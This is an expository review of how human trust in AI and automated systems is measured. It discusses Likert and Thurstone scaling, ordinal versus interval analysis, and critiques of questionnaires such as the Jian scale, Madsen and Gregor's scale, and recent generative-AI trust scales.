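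Likert's evidence for his method came mainly from a scale of attitudes to war that Daniel Droba had built by Thurstone's procedure. Likert had people answer it by his own method and by Thurstone's. The reliability of the scores was about 0.88 with Likert's five graded options and about 0.76 with Thurstone's scoring. He concluded that his method gave results at least as good with much less work.

Ferguson, in *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, objected that this experiment could not show that judges were unnecessary, because judges had already sorted every statement in Droba's scale. He also pointed out that adding response options is known to raise reliability, up to a limit, so the five options alone could have produced the gain. Likert had also built a scale of internationalism without judges, but it correlated only 0.67 with Droba's scale, and the two may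 have measured different attitudes.

For a fairer test, Ferguson took scales that other researchers had carefully built by Likert's method and asked 100 people to sort the statements by how favourable they were, as Thurstone's judges would have done. In most of the scales, they judged nearly all the statements to be either very favourable or very unfavourable. Only the economic conservatism scale had statements spread widely enough for him to score it by both methods, and the two sets of scores correlated 0.70. Ferguson concluded that Likert's method still needed judges.

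His finding is what Likert's procedure should produce. "This AI is useful for some things and useless for others" marks the middle of a Thurstone scale well. But people who trust the AI completely and people who don't trust it at all will both disagree with it, so the item fails to separate high scorers from low ones, and Likert's method removes it. A Likert scale doesn't need such items because people with middling attitudes can choose middling answers to strong statements. The missing statements are therefore a fault only if the researcher wants to use Thurstone's scoring.

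A drawback of the change is that researchers can compare a score of 4.92 on the Jian scale only with other people's scores, because nobody has placed any statement at that point on the scale.

### A popular format is not a validated questionnaire

The word "scale" causes confusion because many papers use "five-point Likert scale" for both a set of five items and a row of five response options. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calling the row of options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a "response format" and keeping "Likert scale" for the whole set of items.

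The distinction between a set of items and its response format matters because researchers can validate only the items, and only for a particular use. A response format has no content, so it cannot be a valid or invalid measure of trust. The popularity of the Likert format is therefore not evidence that a particular trust questionnaire is valid, just as the popularity of multiple-choice questions is not evidence that a particular history exam is good.

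Some recent studies mention the format's popularity when they justify a measure. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 people in the United States saw answers to search queries, presented either as the work of generative AI or as ordinary search results. Participants used a seven-point format to rate their agreement with five statements: that the response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral explain that research on web information commonly treats trust as having five dimensions, "all measured on a Likert scale", and that earlier work had extensively validated the five-item measure.

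The earlier validation is relevant if the items and their use are similar enough. But Li and Aral list the dimensions as accuracy, believability, consistency, completeness and trustworthiness, while their questionnaire asks about bias instead of consistency, and a consistent answer can still be biased. The original measure also concerned the credibility of messages, and a person can find one message credible without trusting the system that produced it.

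Li and Aral checked in their own data that the five answers were correlated (coefficient alpha was above 0.87 throughout) and that a factor analysis supported a single underlying variable. Those checks don't establish whether the variable is trust or general approval of the text. Participants gave lower ratings to the same information when they believed that AI had produced it, and higher ratings to AI answers with reference links, even when the links were broken or invented. These are real effects on how people judge the answers, whether or not "trust" is the best word for what the ratings measure.

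### Building a trust questionnaire in 2025

In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) describe in unusual detail how they built a new 16-item questionnaire for people without expertise in AI. They mention that Likert scales are widely used, but they tested their own items at length. The scenario throughout was AI that assesses a person's risk of cancer or other illness.

| Stage | People | Items at the end |
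|---|---|---|
| Review of earlier research | none | 18 |
| First survey and group discussion | 53 and 8 | 40 |
| Ratings by experts | 7 | 16 |
| Interviews about wording | 9 | 16, some reworded |
| Main survey | 300 | 16 |
| Second survey | 304 | 16 |

They began with the literature and settled on six factors that influence trust: perceived competence, reliability, understandability and helpfulness, plus faith in the system and personal attachment to it. They wrote three items for each. Fifty-three people then read a story about AI that screens for breast cancer and rated how important each item was. The only item rated low was a statement about feeling a sense of loss if the app became unavailable.

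A group discussion with eight university students and staff suggested two more factors, the credibility of the institutions behind the system and the user's control over decisions. Larasati and colleagues had at first left out institutional credibility because an earlier theory treated it as separate from trust in a specific technology. After the discussion, they wrote five items for each of the eight factors, for a total of 40.

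Seven experts rated how well each item represented its factor. The basic measure was the share of experts who gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Because some agreement happens by luck, Larasati and colleagues adjusted this share with the formula

κ = (share − chance) / (1 − chance)

where "chance" is the probability of getting that number of approvals if every expert tossed a coin. For six approvals out of seven, the share is 0.857 and the chance is 7/128, or about 0.055, so κ = 0.802 / 0.945 = 0.85. With four approvals, κ falls to 0.41. Sixteen items had too little support and went. Choosing the best of the rest, and then removing the less clear ones, left two items for each factor.

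Asking people what the items meant to them, in the nine interviews, revealed unclear wording. Participants read "appropriate methods" variously as ethical methods, methods that get the job done, and methods that human professionals use. Most took "suitable for my style" to be about lifestyle, and one person mentioned yoga apps. Another thought "vendors" referred to food. Larasati and colleagues changed "style" to "preference" and "vendors" to "companies", but the final questionnaire still includes "appropriate methods". It also includes the item about a sense of loss, which the first group had rated as unimportant.

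Several of the final items also break Thurstone's rule against double-barrelled statements. One combines two claims, that the person likes using the system because it suits them and that they always want to use it. Someone who likes the system but wants to use it only occasionally has no clear way to answer. The word "because" adds another problem, since people must also report why they like the system. The two helpfulness items are almost the same sentence about the system giving effective and responsive help when the person needs it. People will answer them alike, but that is little evidence that either is a good item. All 16 items are favourable to the AI, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will get a high score.

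In the main survey, 300 people watched a two-minute video about health apps and answered the 16 items in a seven-point format. Larasati and colleagues kept all 16 items because a factor analysis supported their eight-factor structure, whereas Likert would have used the answers to discard weak items. In the second survey, people tried prototypes of health systems and answered the questions twice, 30 minutes to an hour apart.

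Larasati and colleagues call the finished questionnaire "empirically reliable and valid", though some of their own tests went against this. Five pairs of factors overlapped so much that the answers did not clearly distinguish them, and perceived reliability and helpfulness overlapped the most. A respondent's eight factor scores therefore contain much less information than eight independent measurements would.

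Larasati and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers to a single question about trust from the 16 items, and concluded that prediction had failed because only three items clearly contributed on their own. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it sounds, because when items overlap heavily, it is hard to separate their contributions in a regression, even if they predict well together. Each factor on its own correlated with the single question, from 0.58 for understandability to 0.85 for faith. The bigger problem is using a single question as the test. Researchers build long questionnaires because they doubt that one question is enough, so agreement with one question is weak evidence that a long questionnaire works. Larasati and colleagues accept that behaviour such as reliance would be a better test.

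### How many items and how many options

The main statistical reason to use several items is that their random errors partly cancel. Suppose each answer equals the person's attitude plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the errors on different items are unrelated. The error in an average of k items then has a standard deviation of 1.2 / √k points, which is 0.6 for four items and about 0.35 for twelve. Errors that all the items share do not cancel. If a chatbot's politeness raises every answer by half a point, it raises the average by half a point, however many items there are.

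Several items can also cover several parts of a construct. According to the studies that Schrum and colleagues review, one item is enough for something concrete and simple, such as how much a person likes a product, but not for something as complex as trust in a robot. Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four items for a scale and no more than 40 in a whole survey, because tired people answer carelessly. A researcher who wants to record trust after each of 50 decisions cannot ask 12 items every time, and may reasonably use a single question and accept more error in each score to see how the scores change.

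The evidence on the number of options is less settled. Likert had no theoretical reason for choosing five and thought other numbers might suit. Of the studies Schrum and colleagues cite, one found that formats with four or fewer options were the least reliable and those with seven to nine the most. Another found no further benefit above six, and a third found that the best number was between four and six. In a simulation, eleven options worked best, but more options make real respondents think harder, and one experiment found that answer quality fell above eleven. Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine options, and towards the lower end if the survey is long or the task demanding. The usual five-point and seven-point formats both fall in this range, so the choice between them is unlikely to ruin a study.

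Whether to include a neutral midpoint depends more on the situation. Omitting it forces people with no leaning to pick a side, but including it gives people who don't want to think an easy answer. Schrum and colleagues suggest including a midpoint before people have met a robot, and say researchers might leave it out afterwards, when participants should have come to trust or distrust the robot. The second suggestion is doubtful for trust in AI, because someone who has seen a system succeed and fail about equally often may have a firm opinion that lies in the middle. A separate "no opinion" option would distinguish this person from someone who has no idea.

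If every option has a label, respondents know what each one means, but they may not see "slightly agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" as evenly spaced. Numbering the options and labelling only the ends may encourage respondents to space them evenly, as Thurstone's judges tried to do with their mostly unlabelled piles, but each respondent then has to decide what a number such as 5 means.

### What an average assumes

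In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished levels of measurement by what the numbers represent. At the ordinal level they represent only order, like places in a race, where the gap in time between first and second may differ greatly from the gap between second and third. At the interval level, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the attribute. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example. Neither level has a true zero, so neither supports statements about ratios, which require what Stevens called the ratio level.

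Ratios of Likert scores are not meaningful because they depend on which number is assigned to the lowest option. In the chatbot video study, average trust was 4.57 among viewers of the accurate chatbot and 2.00 among viewers of the inaccurate one, a ratio of about 2.3. If the researchers had numbered the seven options from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have produced averages of 3.57 and 1.00, a ratio of about 3.6.

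The order of two averages is more robust, but it also depends on spacing. Consider two invented groups who answer a single trust item on a five-point format. Everyone in group A answers 4. In group B, 60% answer 3 and 40% answer 5. The averages are

- group A: 4.0
- group B: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8

so group A seems to trust the AI more. Now suppose that moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes twice as much extra trust as any other step. The top answer should then count as 6, and group B's average becomes 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. Group B now trusts the AI more, although nobody has changed an answer.

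More generally, group A has the higher average only if the step from 4 to 5 is less than 1.5 times the step from 3 to 4. If the numbers have interval meaning, the researcher can treat the steps as equal, and group A's average is higher. If they have only ordinal meaning, any spacing that keeps the options in order is equally valid, so neither group can be said to have the higher average.

Sometimes one group's average is higher than another's however the options are spaced. This happens when, for every option, the share of the first group that chose that option or a higher one is at least as large as the second group's share, and for at least one option it is larger. Researchers can check this from the full distribution of answers, which many papers don't print. In the example, everyone in group A chose 4 or higher, compared with 40% of group B, but 40% of group B chose 5 and nobody in group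 A did. Each group is ahead at one of these options, so which average is higher depends on the spacing.

Comparisons of changes are less secure. If an explanation moves novices from 2 to 3 and experts from 5 to 6, the claim that it helped both groups equally holds only if the two steps are the same size.

### Whether the assumption matters in practice

Susan Jamieson argued in a 2004 article for medical educators that researchers should not assume equal steps between the options of a Likert format. She recommended summarizing the answers with medians or frequencies instead of means, and using statistical tests that rely only on their order. In the example, the median is 4 for group A and 3 for group B, however the options are spaced. But group B's median would also be 3 if everybody in the group had answered 3, so it doesn't show that 40% of them chose the highest option.

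Geoff Norman replied to this criticism in 2010, arguing that the usual statistical tests, such as the t-test, are robust, meaning that they give nearly correct error rates even when data do not meet their assumptions. He also found that correlations calculated from real ratings were almost identical to those calculated from the ratings' ranks. He added that critics often discuss single items, while researchers usually analyse sums of several. Likert's own result supports this view, since his two ways of spacing the options gave totals that correlated 0.99.

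Norman's argument about error rates is strong, though there are exceptions. Schrum and colleagues cite a comparison in which the t-test gave more false positives than a rank-based test with samples of 5 to 15, and other studies that found problems when answers clustered at one end of the scale. But low error rates do not solve the problem of groups A and B. With a large enough sample, a t-test will correctly detect that group A has the higher average of the assigned numbers, but it cannot settle the dispute over whether the group with the higher average also has more trust. Likert's correlation doesn't settle it either, because two scorings can rank individuals almost identically and still differ on which of two groups with close averages is higher.

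In 2018, Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke used simulations to show that treating ordinal answers as interval data can produce false positives, hide real differences, and even reverse their direction. Averaging several items did not remove these errors.

A reversal can happen even when the steps between options are equal. Suppose trust follows a normal distribution within each group, and people choose whichever of the options 1 to 5 is nearest to their level of trust, so everyone above 4.5 chooses 5. Group C has an average trust of 4.5 and little variation (a standard deviation of 0.5). Group D has a higher average, 5.0, but much more variation (a standard deviation of 2). The answers will average about 4.48 in group C and 4.23 in group D, so the group with more trust gets the lower score. The format caps the answers of group D's enthusiasts at 5 but leaves room for its sceptics' low answers.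 Adding more items with the same five options would not help, since the enthusiasts would reach the limit on those too. Opinions about a new AI system may well be as divided as in group D.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models. Such a model assumes that attitudes in each group are normally distributed and that people move from one option to the next at certain thresholds. It then estimates the thresholds, averages and spreads that best explain how many people chose each option. It could recover the correct order of groups C and D, but it relies on the assumption of normality, which Thurstone rejected. Where opinion splits into two camps, a single normal curve will describe it badly.

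So researchers who compare trust between groups have good reason to try more than one analysis. If averages, full distributions and an ordered model all lead to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on the spacing of the options. A small difference in averages is poor evidence that one group trusts the AI more when the other analyses disagree.

### Whether trust is a quantity at all

Jamieson and Norman disagree about how well a set of numbers captures amounts of an attitude. The psychologist Joel Michell raises the more basic question of how anybody knows that an attitude comes in amounts. In his view, the claim that an attribute is quantitative is an empirical hypothesis that psychologists have usually assumed without testing.

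An attribute is a quantity only if its values are ordered and the differences between them add up. Length can be tested directly, because two rods laid end to end have a total length equal to the sum of the two. Trust can't be physically compared like this, but people's judgements about differences in their trust allow an indirect test. Suppose someone considers two sets of three AI systems and says their trust drops more from the first system to the second in set one than in set two, and also more from the second to the third. If trust is a quantity, and the person can report differences in it accurately, their trust must also drop more from the first system to the third in set one than in set two. Frequent violations of this pattern would suggest that no set of numbers can represent the person's trust at the interval level.

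Coefficient alpha and factor analysis do not test this condition, because both analyze correlations between the numbers and so assume that the numbers are worth correlating. The ordered-probit model does not test it either, since it assumes a hidden quantity behind the answers.

Thurstone recognized part of the problem when he wrote that we readily say one woman is more beautiful than another, or one man better educated, but admit if pressed that the two may have little in common. He answered that the scale behind such comparisons may be purely conceptual and need not exist as a yardstick does. This justifies using a scale as a convenient summary, but it doesn't show that its steps correspond to equal amounts of anything. Michell's objection applies most strongly to claims about the size of effects, such as "explanations raised trust by 0.4 points". Claims about order require much weaker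 assumptions. If nearly everyone who saw a chatbot make mistakes gave it a lower rating than nearly everyone who saw it answer correctly, the difference would be clear even if trust were not a quantity.

### How researchers use these numbers

To check how well researchers follow the usual advice, Schrum and colleagues examined 110 papers that used Likert-type questions, all from the 2016 to 2019 meetings of the International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. Only three applied proper tests to properly designed scales.

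The errors varied in seriousness. About 29% of the papers called a single item a Likert scale, which is mainly a naming error. An average of 37% had design or reporting problems, such as too few items or no reported alpha, and 31% gave means and standard deviations for single items. More than half used tests such as the t-test without reporting whether the data met the tests' assumptions. About 11% ran many tests on individual items without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to the papers in this last group that gave enough detail, on average 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant.

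Three out of 110 is an alarming figure, but it depends on a demanding standard. A paper could fail for omitting a check that its data would have passed, and Norman would not accept that every analysis on the list was a mistake. Schrum and colleagues say that their audit does not refute any paper's conclusions, and they admit to having made such errors in their own earlier work. Their standard is lenient in one respect, because they accept that sums of items are interval data, an assumption that Liddell and Kruschke's results and Michell's objection both cast doubt on.

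They advise researchers to use an established scale if a suitable one exists, and otherwise to test a new one thoroughly.

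## The questionnaires in use for trust in AI

Researchers can choose from many established trust scales. Kohn and colleagues listed 16 kinds of self-report measure in studies of automation up to June 2020, and more have appeared since. The Jian scale was by far the most used of those with a published source.

### From 138 words to 12 items

Researchers had developed most earlier trust questionnaires by starting with a theory of trust and writing items for each part of it, so the items depended on the theory. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues started with words instead in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), a report for the US Air Force that preceded the 2000 article. They wanted to know what people associate with trust, whether distrust is its opposite, and whether trust in machines differs from trust in people.

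Jian and colleagues took 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each was related to trust. The students also described trust and distrust in writing, which supplied more words. After removing words that seemed irrelevant or ambiguous, Jian and colleagues had 96 left. They kept "familiarity", which raters had judged unrelated to trust, because older questionnaires had used it.

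Next, 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Some thought about people, some about automated systems, and some about trust in general. For automated systems, the words most related to trust were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity", so these students disagreed with the first group about "familiarity". Jian and colleagues kept the 30 words most strongly related to trust, positively or negatively.

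Finally, 30 students rated the similarity of every pair of these 30 words, which took 435 ratings each. Only ten of the students had automated systems in mind. Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar items, to sort the words into 12 groups, and wrote one statement for each group. They partly chose the number 12 themselves, because they set the cut-off to give about as many groups as an earlier analysis had suggested.

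Some groups were much larger than others. "Deception", "lie", "cheat" and four other words became the item "The system is deceptive", while "entrust" alone became "I can trust the system". The group behind "The system is reliable" contains "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love", though readers would be unlikely to guess from the item that it covers "love".

*Trust in Automation*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a collection of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University, rates the Jian scale at 46% because the original article passed 6 of 13 checks. (Other questionnaires have similar names, but the entry lists the Jian scale's items and article.) The article reported, for example, where the words came from and how Jian and colleagues removed some of them, but it did not define trust or test reliability or validity. The reviewers could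 not tell whether anybody had tried out the 12 finished statements. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said that it still needed validation. The rating therefore reflects how well the article documented the scale's construction, and does not account for later tests, such as *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, in which McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) judged the scale valid and reliable for AI.

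The reviewers also noticed that the 12 groups seem to match the diagram for trust between people, not the one for trust in machines. The 1998 report has the same mismatch. If its captions are right, the best-known questionnaire on trust in automation is based on words that students grouped while thinking about other people. More likely, the captions were swapped, because the text describes "fidelity" and "loyalty" as a pair for machines but not for people, and the published groups fit that description.

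### What follows from starting with words

People associate a word with trust for many reasons. It may name something that causes trust, such as reliability, or something that often accompanies it, such as friendship. Without a definition of trust, a researcher cannot decide which of these belong in a measure of it. Several of the 12 items are about causes of trust, but none is about the person's willingness to depend on the system for something that matters.

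For automated systems, the words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95, and Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and need only one score. Because this correlation is across words rather than people, it shows only that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings. A person can still feel both, as parents at a graduation may feel both joy and sadness. Only ratings of a particular AI can show whether people who trust it more also distrust it less.

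Starting with words keeps the items in everyday vocabulary and doesn't commit the researcher to any one theory, which may be part of why so many fields have adopted them.

### The main alternatives

Most of the other questionnaires have a clearer link to a theory or a particular use. Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published theirs in 2000 for programs that advise people on decisions. Moritz Körber's, from 2018, draws on the models of trust by Lee and See and by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) for robots, and Kristin Schaefer's scale is also for robots. Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a short scale for explainable AI. Brittany Holthausen and colleagues built a situational trust scale for automated driving. It is based on a distinction between a person's general tendency to trust, trust learned from experience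 with a system, and trust in a particular situation.

| Questionnaire | Made for | Items | What they cover | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | Automated systems | 12 | Trust and distrust | "I am wary of the system" |
| Madsen and Gregor | Decision aids | 25 | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith, attachment | "It is easy to follow what the system does" |
| Körber | Automated systems | 19 | Reliability and competence, understanding, familiarity, developers' intentions, general propensity to trust, trust | "I trust the system" |
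| MDMT | Robots | 16 | Performance and moral qualities | "Sincere" |
| Schaefer | Robots | 40, or 14 in the short form | What share of the time the robot will do various things | "Function successfully" |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Explainable AI | 8 | Confidence, predictability, reliability, speed and others | "I am wary of the tool" |
| Situational trust scale | Automated driving | 6 | Trust, risk and the vehicle's judgement in one situation | "I trust the automation in this situation" |

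Madsen and Gregor's scale has five items for each of its five parts. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the scale, reports that the emotional parts were the strongest indicators of trust, but that nobody had yet published a full validation. Later researchers have borrowed heavily from the scale. For example, Larasati and colleagues tested items about "appropriate methods" and a "sense of loss" that are worded almost the same as Madsen and Gregor's.

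In 2017 Eric Chancey and colleagues revised the scale to fit Lee and See's account. They kept three of its five parts, renaming reliability as performance, understandability as process, and faith as purpose. Faith matches purpose only loosely. Purpose is about why the makers built the system, but Madsen and Gregor's original faith items cover things like believing advice that seems unusual, and none is about the makers or their aims.

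Körber's questionnaire separates trust from its causes better than most. Only two of its items are about trust itself, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", and the rest cover things that may lead to it. Researchers can therefore test whether, for example, better understanding goes with more trust. Some researchers average all 19 items into one score, which no longer separates trust from its causes.

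In the MDMT, people rate a machine on words such as "capable" and "ethical", and may skip any word that doesn't fit it. This helps with the problem that people who regard an AI as a tool have no obvious way to answer an item about integrity. It creates a smaller problem for scoring, because two people's averages may be based on different words.

Schaefer's format makes it easier to judge whether trust is too high or too low. People estimate what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully" or "have errors", and a researcher can compare the estimate with the robot's record. If people expect success 90% of the time and the robot succeeds 70% of the time, they expect too much. However, the answer is an estimate of performance. Other items in the long form, such as "be friendly" and "keep classified information secure", also suit few AI systems.

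Hoffman and colleagues' scale reuses items from several other scales, including "wary" from the Jian scale and "I like using the system for decision making" from Madsen and Gregor. It also has an item about how quickly the tool works, the kind of factual statement Thurstone advised against.

### New scales for generative AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT hold conversations, give personal advice and sometimes invent facts. Several teams have therefore written scales with items about warmth, honesty or sources, topics on which most older scales have few items.

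Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed the Human-AI Trust Scale through interviews and surveys in China and the United States. They used 1,546 people's answers to find the scale's structure and 1,426 people's answers to check it. The scale has four parts: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The 1995 model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead treats perceived risk as separate from trust, and holds that people weigh one against the other. A patient who trusts a surgeon completely may still think the operation is dangerous, and a scale that counts perceived risk against trust would give that patient a lower trust score.

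Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, combined several methods. They wrote 14 items from earlier theories and questionnaires, tried them on 127 people, and drew on 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school to refine the wording. They then surveyed 934 adults, using about half to find the structure of the answers and the rest to check it. Ten items remained, in three parts:

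- **Instrumental trust:** three items on capability and stable performance, such as whether the tools understand the user's needs.
- **Relational trust:** four items on care, warmth and social skill, such as "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health".
- **Transparency-grounded trust:** three items such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs".

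The transparency items measure what would make people trust AI more, not how much they trust it now, and a person may agree with them because they trust AI very little. Lai and colleagues nevertheless count agreement as trust and average the three parts into an overall score. Suppose one user gives the maximum of 5 to every instrumental and relational item, but 1 to the transparency items because explanations would make no difference. This user scores (5 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 3.67. A more cautious user who answers 4, 4 and 5 scores 4.33, and so appears to trust AI more.

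The first user may be rare, because the three parts were fairly strongly related in the survey. But there is a sign of the problem in the results. With the other two parts held constant, people who scored higher on transparency used AI less often and for fewer purposes. Lai and colleagues chose the conditional wording because many interviewees said they checked AI's answers or wanted to see sources before believing them. Those comments are good evidence that sources matter to trust, but they don't justify counting a wish for sources as part of how much a person trusts AI.

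Lai and colleagues also removed the scale's two items about honesty, because people answered them much as they answered the items about competence. This made the statistical structure cleaner, but the scale no longer covers honesty, which seems important for systems that make things up. The remaining items don't include a direct question about whether people trust the AI they use.

The other recent scales that Lai and colleagues summarise differ widely in what they include. Wang and colleagues' scale covers benevolence, competence and reciprocity. Rafikova and Voronin's has nearly the same eight parts as Larasati and colleagues' questionnaire. Balázs's includes "suspension of critical judgment", so a high score on it partly reflects a failure to think critically, and it would be odd for a company to aim for one.

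### Trust or perceived trustworthiness

Many items in these questionnaires are about the system's competence or honesty, so they measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. Kohn and colleagues used the 1995 model to classify their 16 kinds of measure. Seven, including the Jian scale, Madsen and Gregor's, Körber's and the MDMT, mix perceived trustworthiness with trust. Two cover only perceived trustworthiness, and two cover the general propensity to trust. The other five cover only trust, and most of them are very short, often a single question.

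Madsen and Gregor's 25 items, which *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* reproduces in full, are a mixture. The ten on reliability and technical competence mostly describe the system. The five on understandability are mostly about whether the user can follow the system, and the five on attachment are about liking it. The faith items, such as "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself", come closest to accepting vulnerability.

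This matters most when an experiment acts directly on one of the beliefs. Suppose researchers add explanations to a decision aid and measure trust with the average of all 25 items. The explanations make the system easier to follow, so the five understandability items each rise by 2 points, and nothing else changes. The average rises by 5 × 2 / 25 = 0.4 points, and the researchers report that explanations increase trust, although users only understand the system better. The researchers would have seen this if they had averaged each of the five parts separately.

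In other studies the mixture may do little harm. A hospital that wants to know which of two diagnostic tools its doctors see as more competent and honest should measure perceived trustworthiness. Kohn and colleagues say the Jian scale may be perfectly adequate for evaluating the trustworthiness of a new technology. Items about specific qualities are also more useful to designers than "I trust the system", because a low rating for predictability suggests what to fix.

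### Two scales that disagree

If two questionnaires both measure trust, people who score high on one should usually score high on the other. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, using the Jian scale and Chancey's version of Madsen and Gregor's. They reanalysed data from 129 undergraduates, each of whom had taken part in one of four experiments with a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and watched engine gauges, while an automated alarm that was usually right warned them of problems.

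The two scales sometimes led to different conclusions about the same students:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Jian scale | Chancey's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Difficulty of the joystick task | Lower trust when harder | Lower trust when harder |
| 2023 | Priority given to the joystick task | No clear effect of priority | Priority removed the effect of difficulty on performance ratings |
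| Unpublished at the time | Three tasks at once or two | Higher trust with three | No difference |
| 2024 | Difficulty of the joystick task | No effect | Lower trust when harder |

The 2024 experiment also varied how often a radio task interrupted the students, which affected neither score.

To compare the scales, Yamani and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers fit a structure the researcher specified beforehand. Because students had rated the alarm more than once, the analysis separated differences between students from changes within each student. It supported two factors in the Jian scale (trust and distrust) and three in Chancey's version (performance, process and purpose). Yamani and colleagues then estimated an overall trust factor for each scale, and the two were only weakly related.

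The Jian trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, but the Jian distrust factor predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues concluded, mainly because of the distrust items, that a single score from the Jian scale may be inappropriate. They also said that researchers should not base their arguments on Lee and See's theory and then measure trust with the Jian scale.

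The overall factors are weakly related partly because of how Yamani and colleagues built them. If trust and distrust have little in common, a factor meant to represent what they share has little content and is unlikely to match another scale. The modest link between the Jian trust items and Chancey's version is harder to explain. Both sets of items were supposed to measure the same thing in the same students, so one would expect much more than a small to medium effect.

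The conflicting experimental results are weaker evidence. Two scales may measure the same construct, but the less sensitive one may miss an effect. Yamani and colleagues say that sensitivity needs study. The participants were all students using a basic alarm, and people may judge a chatbot differently because it can mislead them in ways that an alarm can't.

### Why a shared name misleads

Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. In the third experiment in the table, giving students an extra task while they used an alarm raised their trust on the Jian scale but did not change it on Chancey's version. If two laboratories had run this experiment, each with a different scale, someone who read only the summaries would conclude that the first result had failed to replicate. A reviewer who averages many studies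 of "trust" has the same problem, because the average may combine effects on different constructs and describe none of them.

The opposite mistake, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that two things differ because their names do. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, think much of the apparent disorder in trust research comes from this mistake. They collected the most cited and best validated questionnaires on trust in automation and robots, and matched factors that had different names but similar content. They also combined results from experiments that estimated how such factors influence one another. From this they derived a common model, and they argue that a consensus is emerging about the structure of trust in technology. They hypothesize that different questionnaires capture different facets of one underlying psychological structure.

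This is a serious argument against treating every scale as a measure of something new. It may also be compatible with what Yamani and colleagues found. Many theories treat vocabulary and mental arithmetic as facets of intelligence, yet some people are much better at one than the other. The Jian scale and Chancey's version could be related in the same way. In that case, neither score should be reported simply as "trust", just as a vocabulary score shouldn't be reported simply as "intelligence" and expected to match an arithmetic score.

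The agreement among questionnaires is also not fully independent, because their authors borrowed from one another. Chancey and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, which drew on earlier theories, and Hoffman and colleagues reused items from at least two older scales. Similar factors would appear in all of these questionnaires even if the original authors had overlooked something important. Giving many questionnaires to the same people, as Yamani and colleagues did with two, would provide stronger evidence. For now, researchers comparing studies should check that the studies used the same questionnaire, or at least similar items.

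### Choosing a questionnaire

Kohn and colleagues advise researchers to decide first which part of the trust process they want to measure, and how often. Körber's two trust items or Madsen and Gregor's faith items measure trust as an attitude more directly than the total score on a long mixed questionnaire. Researchers studying explanations should keep items about understanding out of the trust score. Those studying chatbots that give emotional support have reason to consider the relational items in the new scales, because the older scales contain little about care or warmth.

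Researchers who track trust from moment to moment can ask participants only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since the last report. Answering takes a second, but the answers don't show how much trust participants had to begin with. If a study needs a single rating, Kohn and colleagues recommend taking an item from an existing scale and citing it, so that others can compare results.

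Reading the items is more informative than reading the title. One can check each item by imagining a person with a high level of the construct and considering whether they would agree with it. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem with "I would trust generative AI tools more if...".

### Changing the words to fit the study

Researchers often reword questionnaire items, partly because even a well-chosen questionnaire seldom fits a study exactly. Any change makes earlier validation less applicable, but keeping the original wording does not help if participants misunderstand it.

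Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) adapted a trust questionnaire for *Humans vs. Robots*, an experiment on pointing. Their 106 participants watched videos in which a human hand, a humanlike robot hand or a three-fingered gripper pointed at one of two boxes, and then rated their trust. In a pilot test, some people who saw the human hand thought "the system" meant the stage around it, so the researchers changed "system" to "arm", even though they cited a recommendation against modifying the questionnaire.

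The change was justified because people who are rating the stage provide no information about trust in the hand, however well other researchers have validated the item. The new word also had to suit all three groups. If one group had rated "the person" and the others "the robot", the wording could have caused a difference in scores. "Arm" was neutral, so everybody answered the same items.

However, the item "The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome" is a reasonable statement about a machine with many parts, and its meaning became narrower when it was reworded to be about an arm. The reworded items still correlated well with one another (coefficient alpha was 0.83), but that doesn't show they kept their meaning. Comparisons among the three hands are therefore much safer than comparisons with scores from other studies. Comparisons with other studies are also harder because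 Merwin and colleagues call their questionnaire the Trust in Automation scale and quote two sample items, of which only the one about harmful outcomes is among the 12 in the Jian scale.

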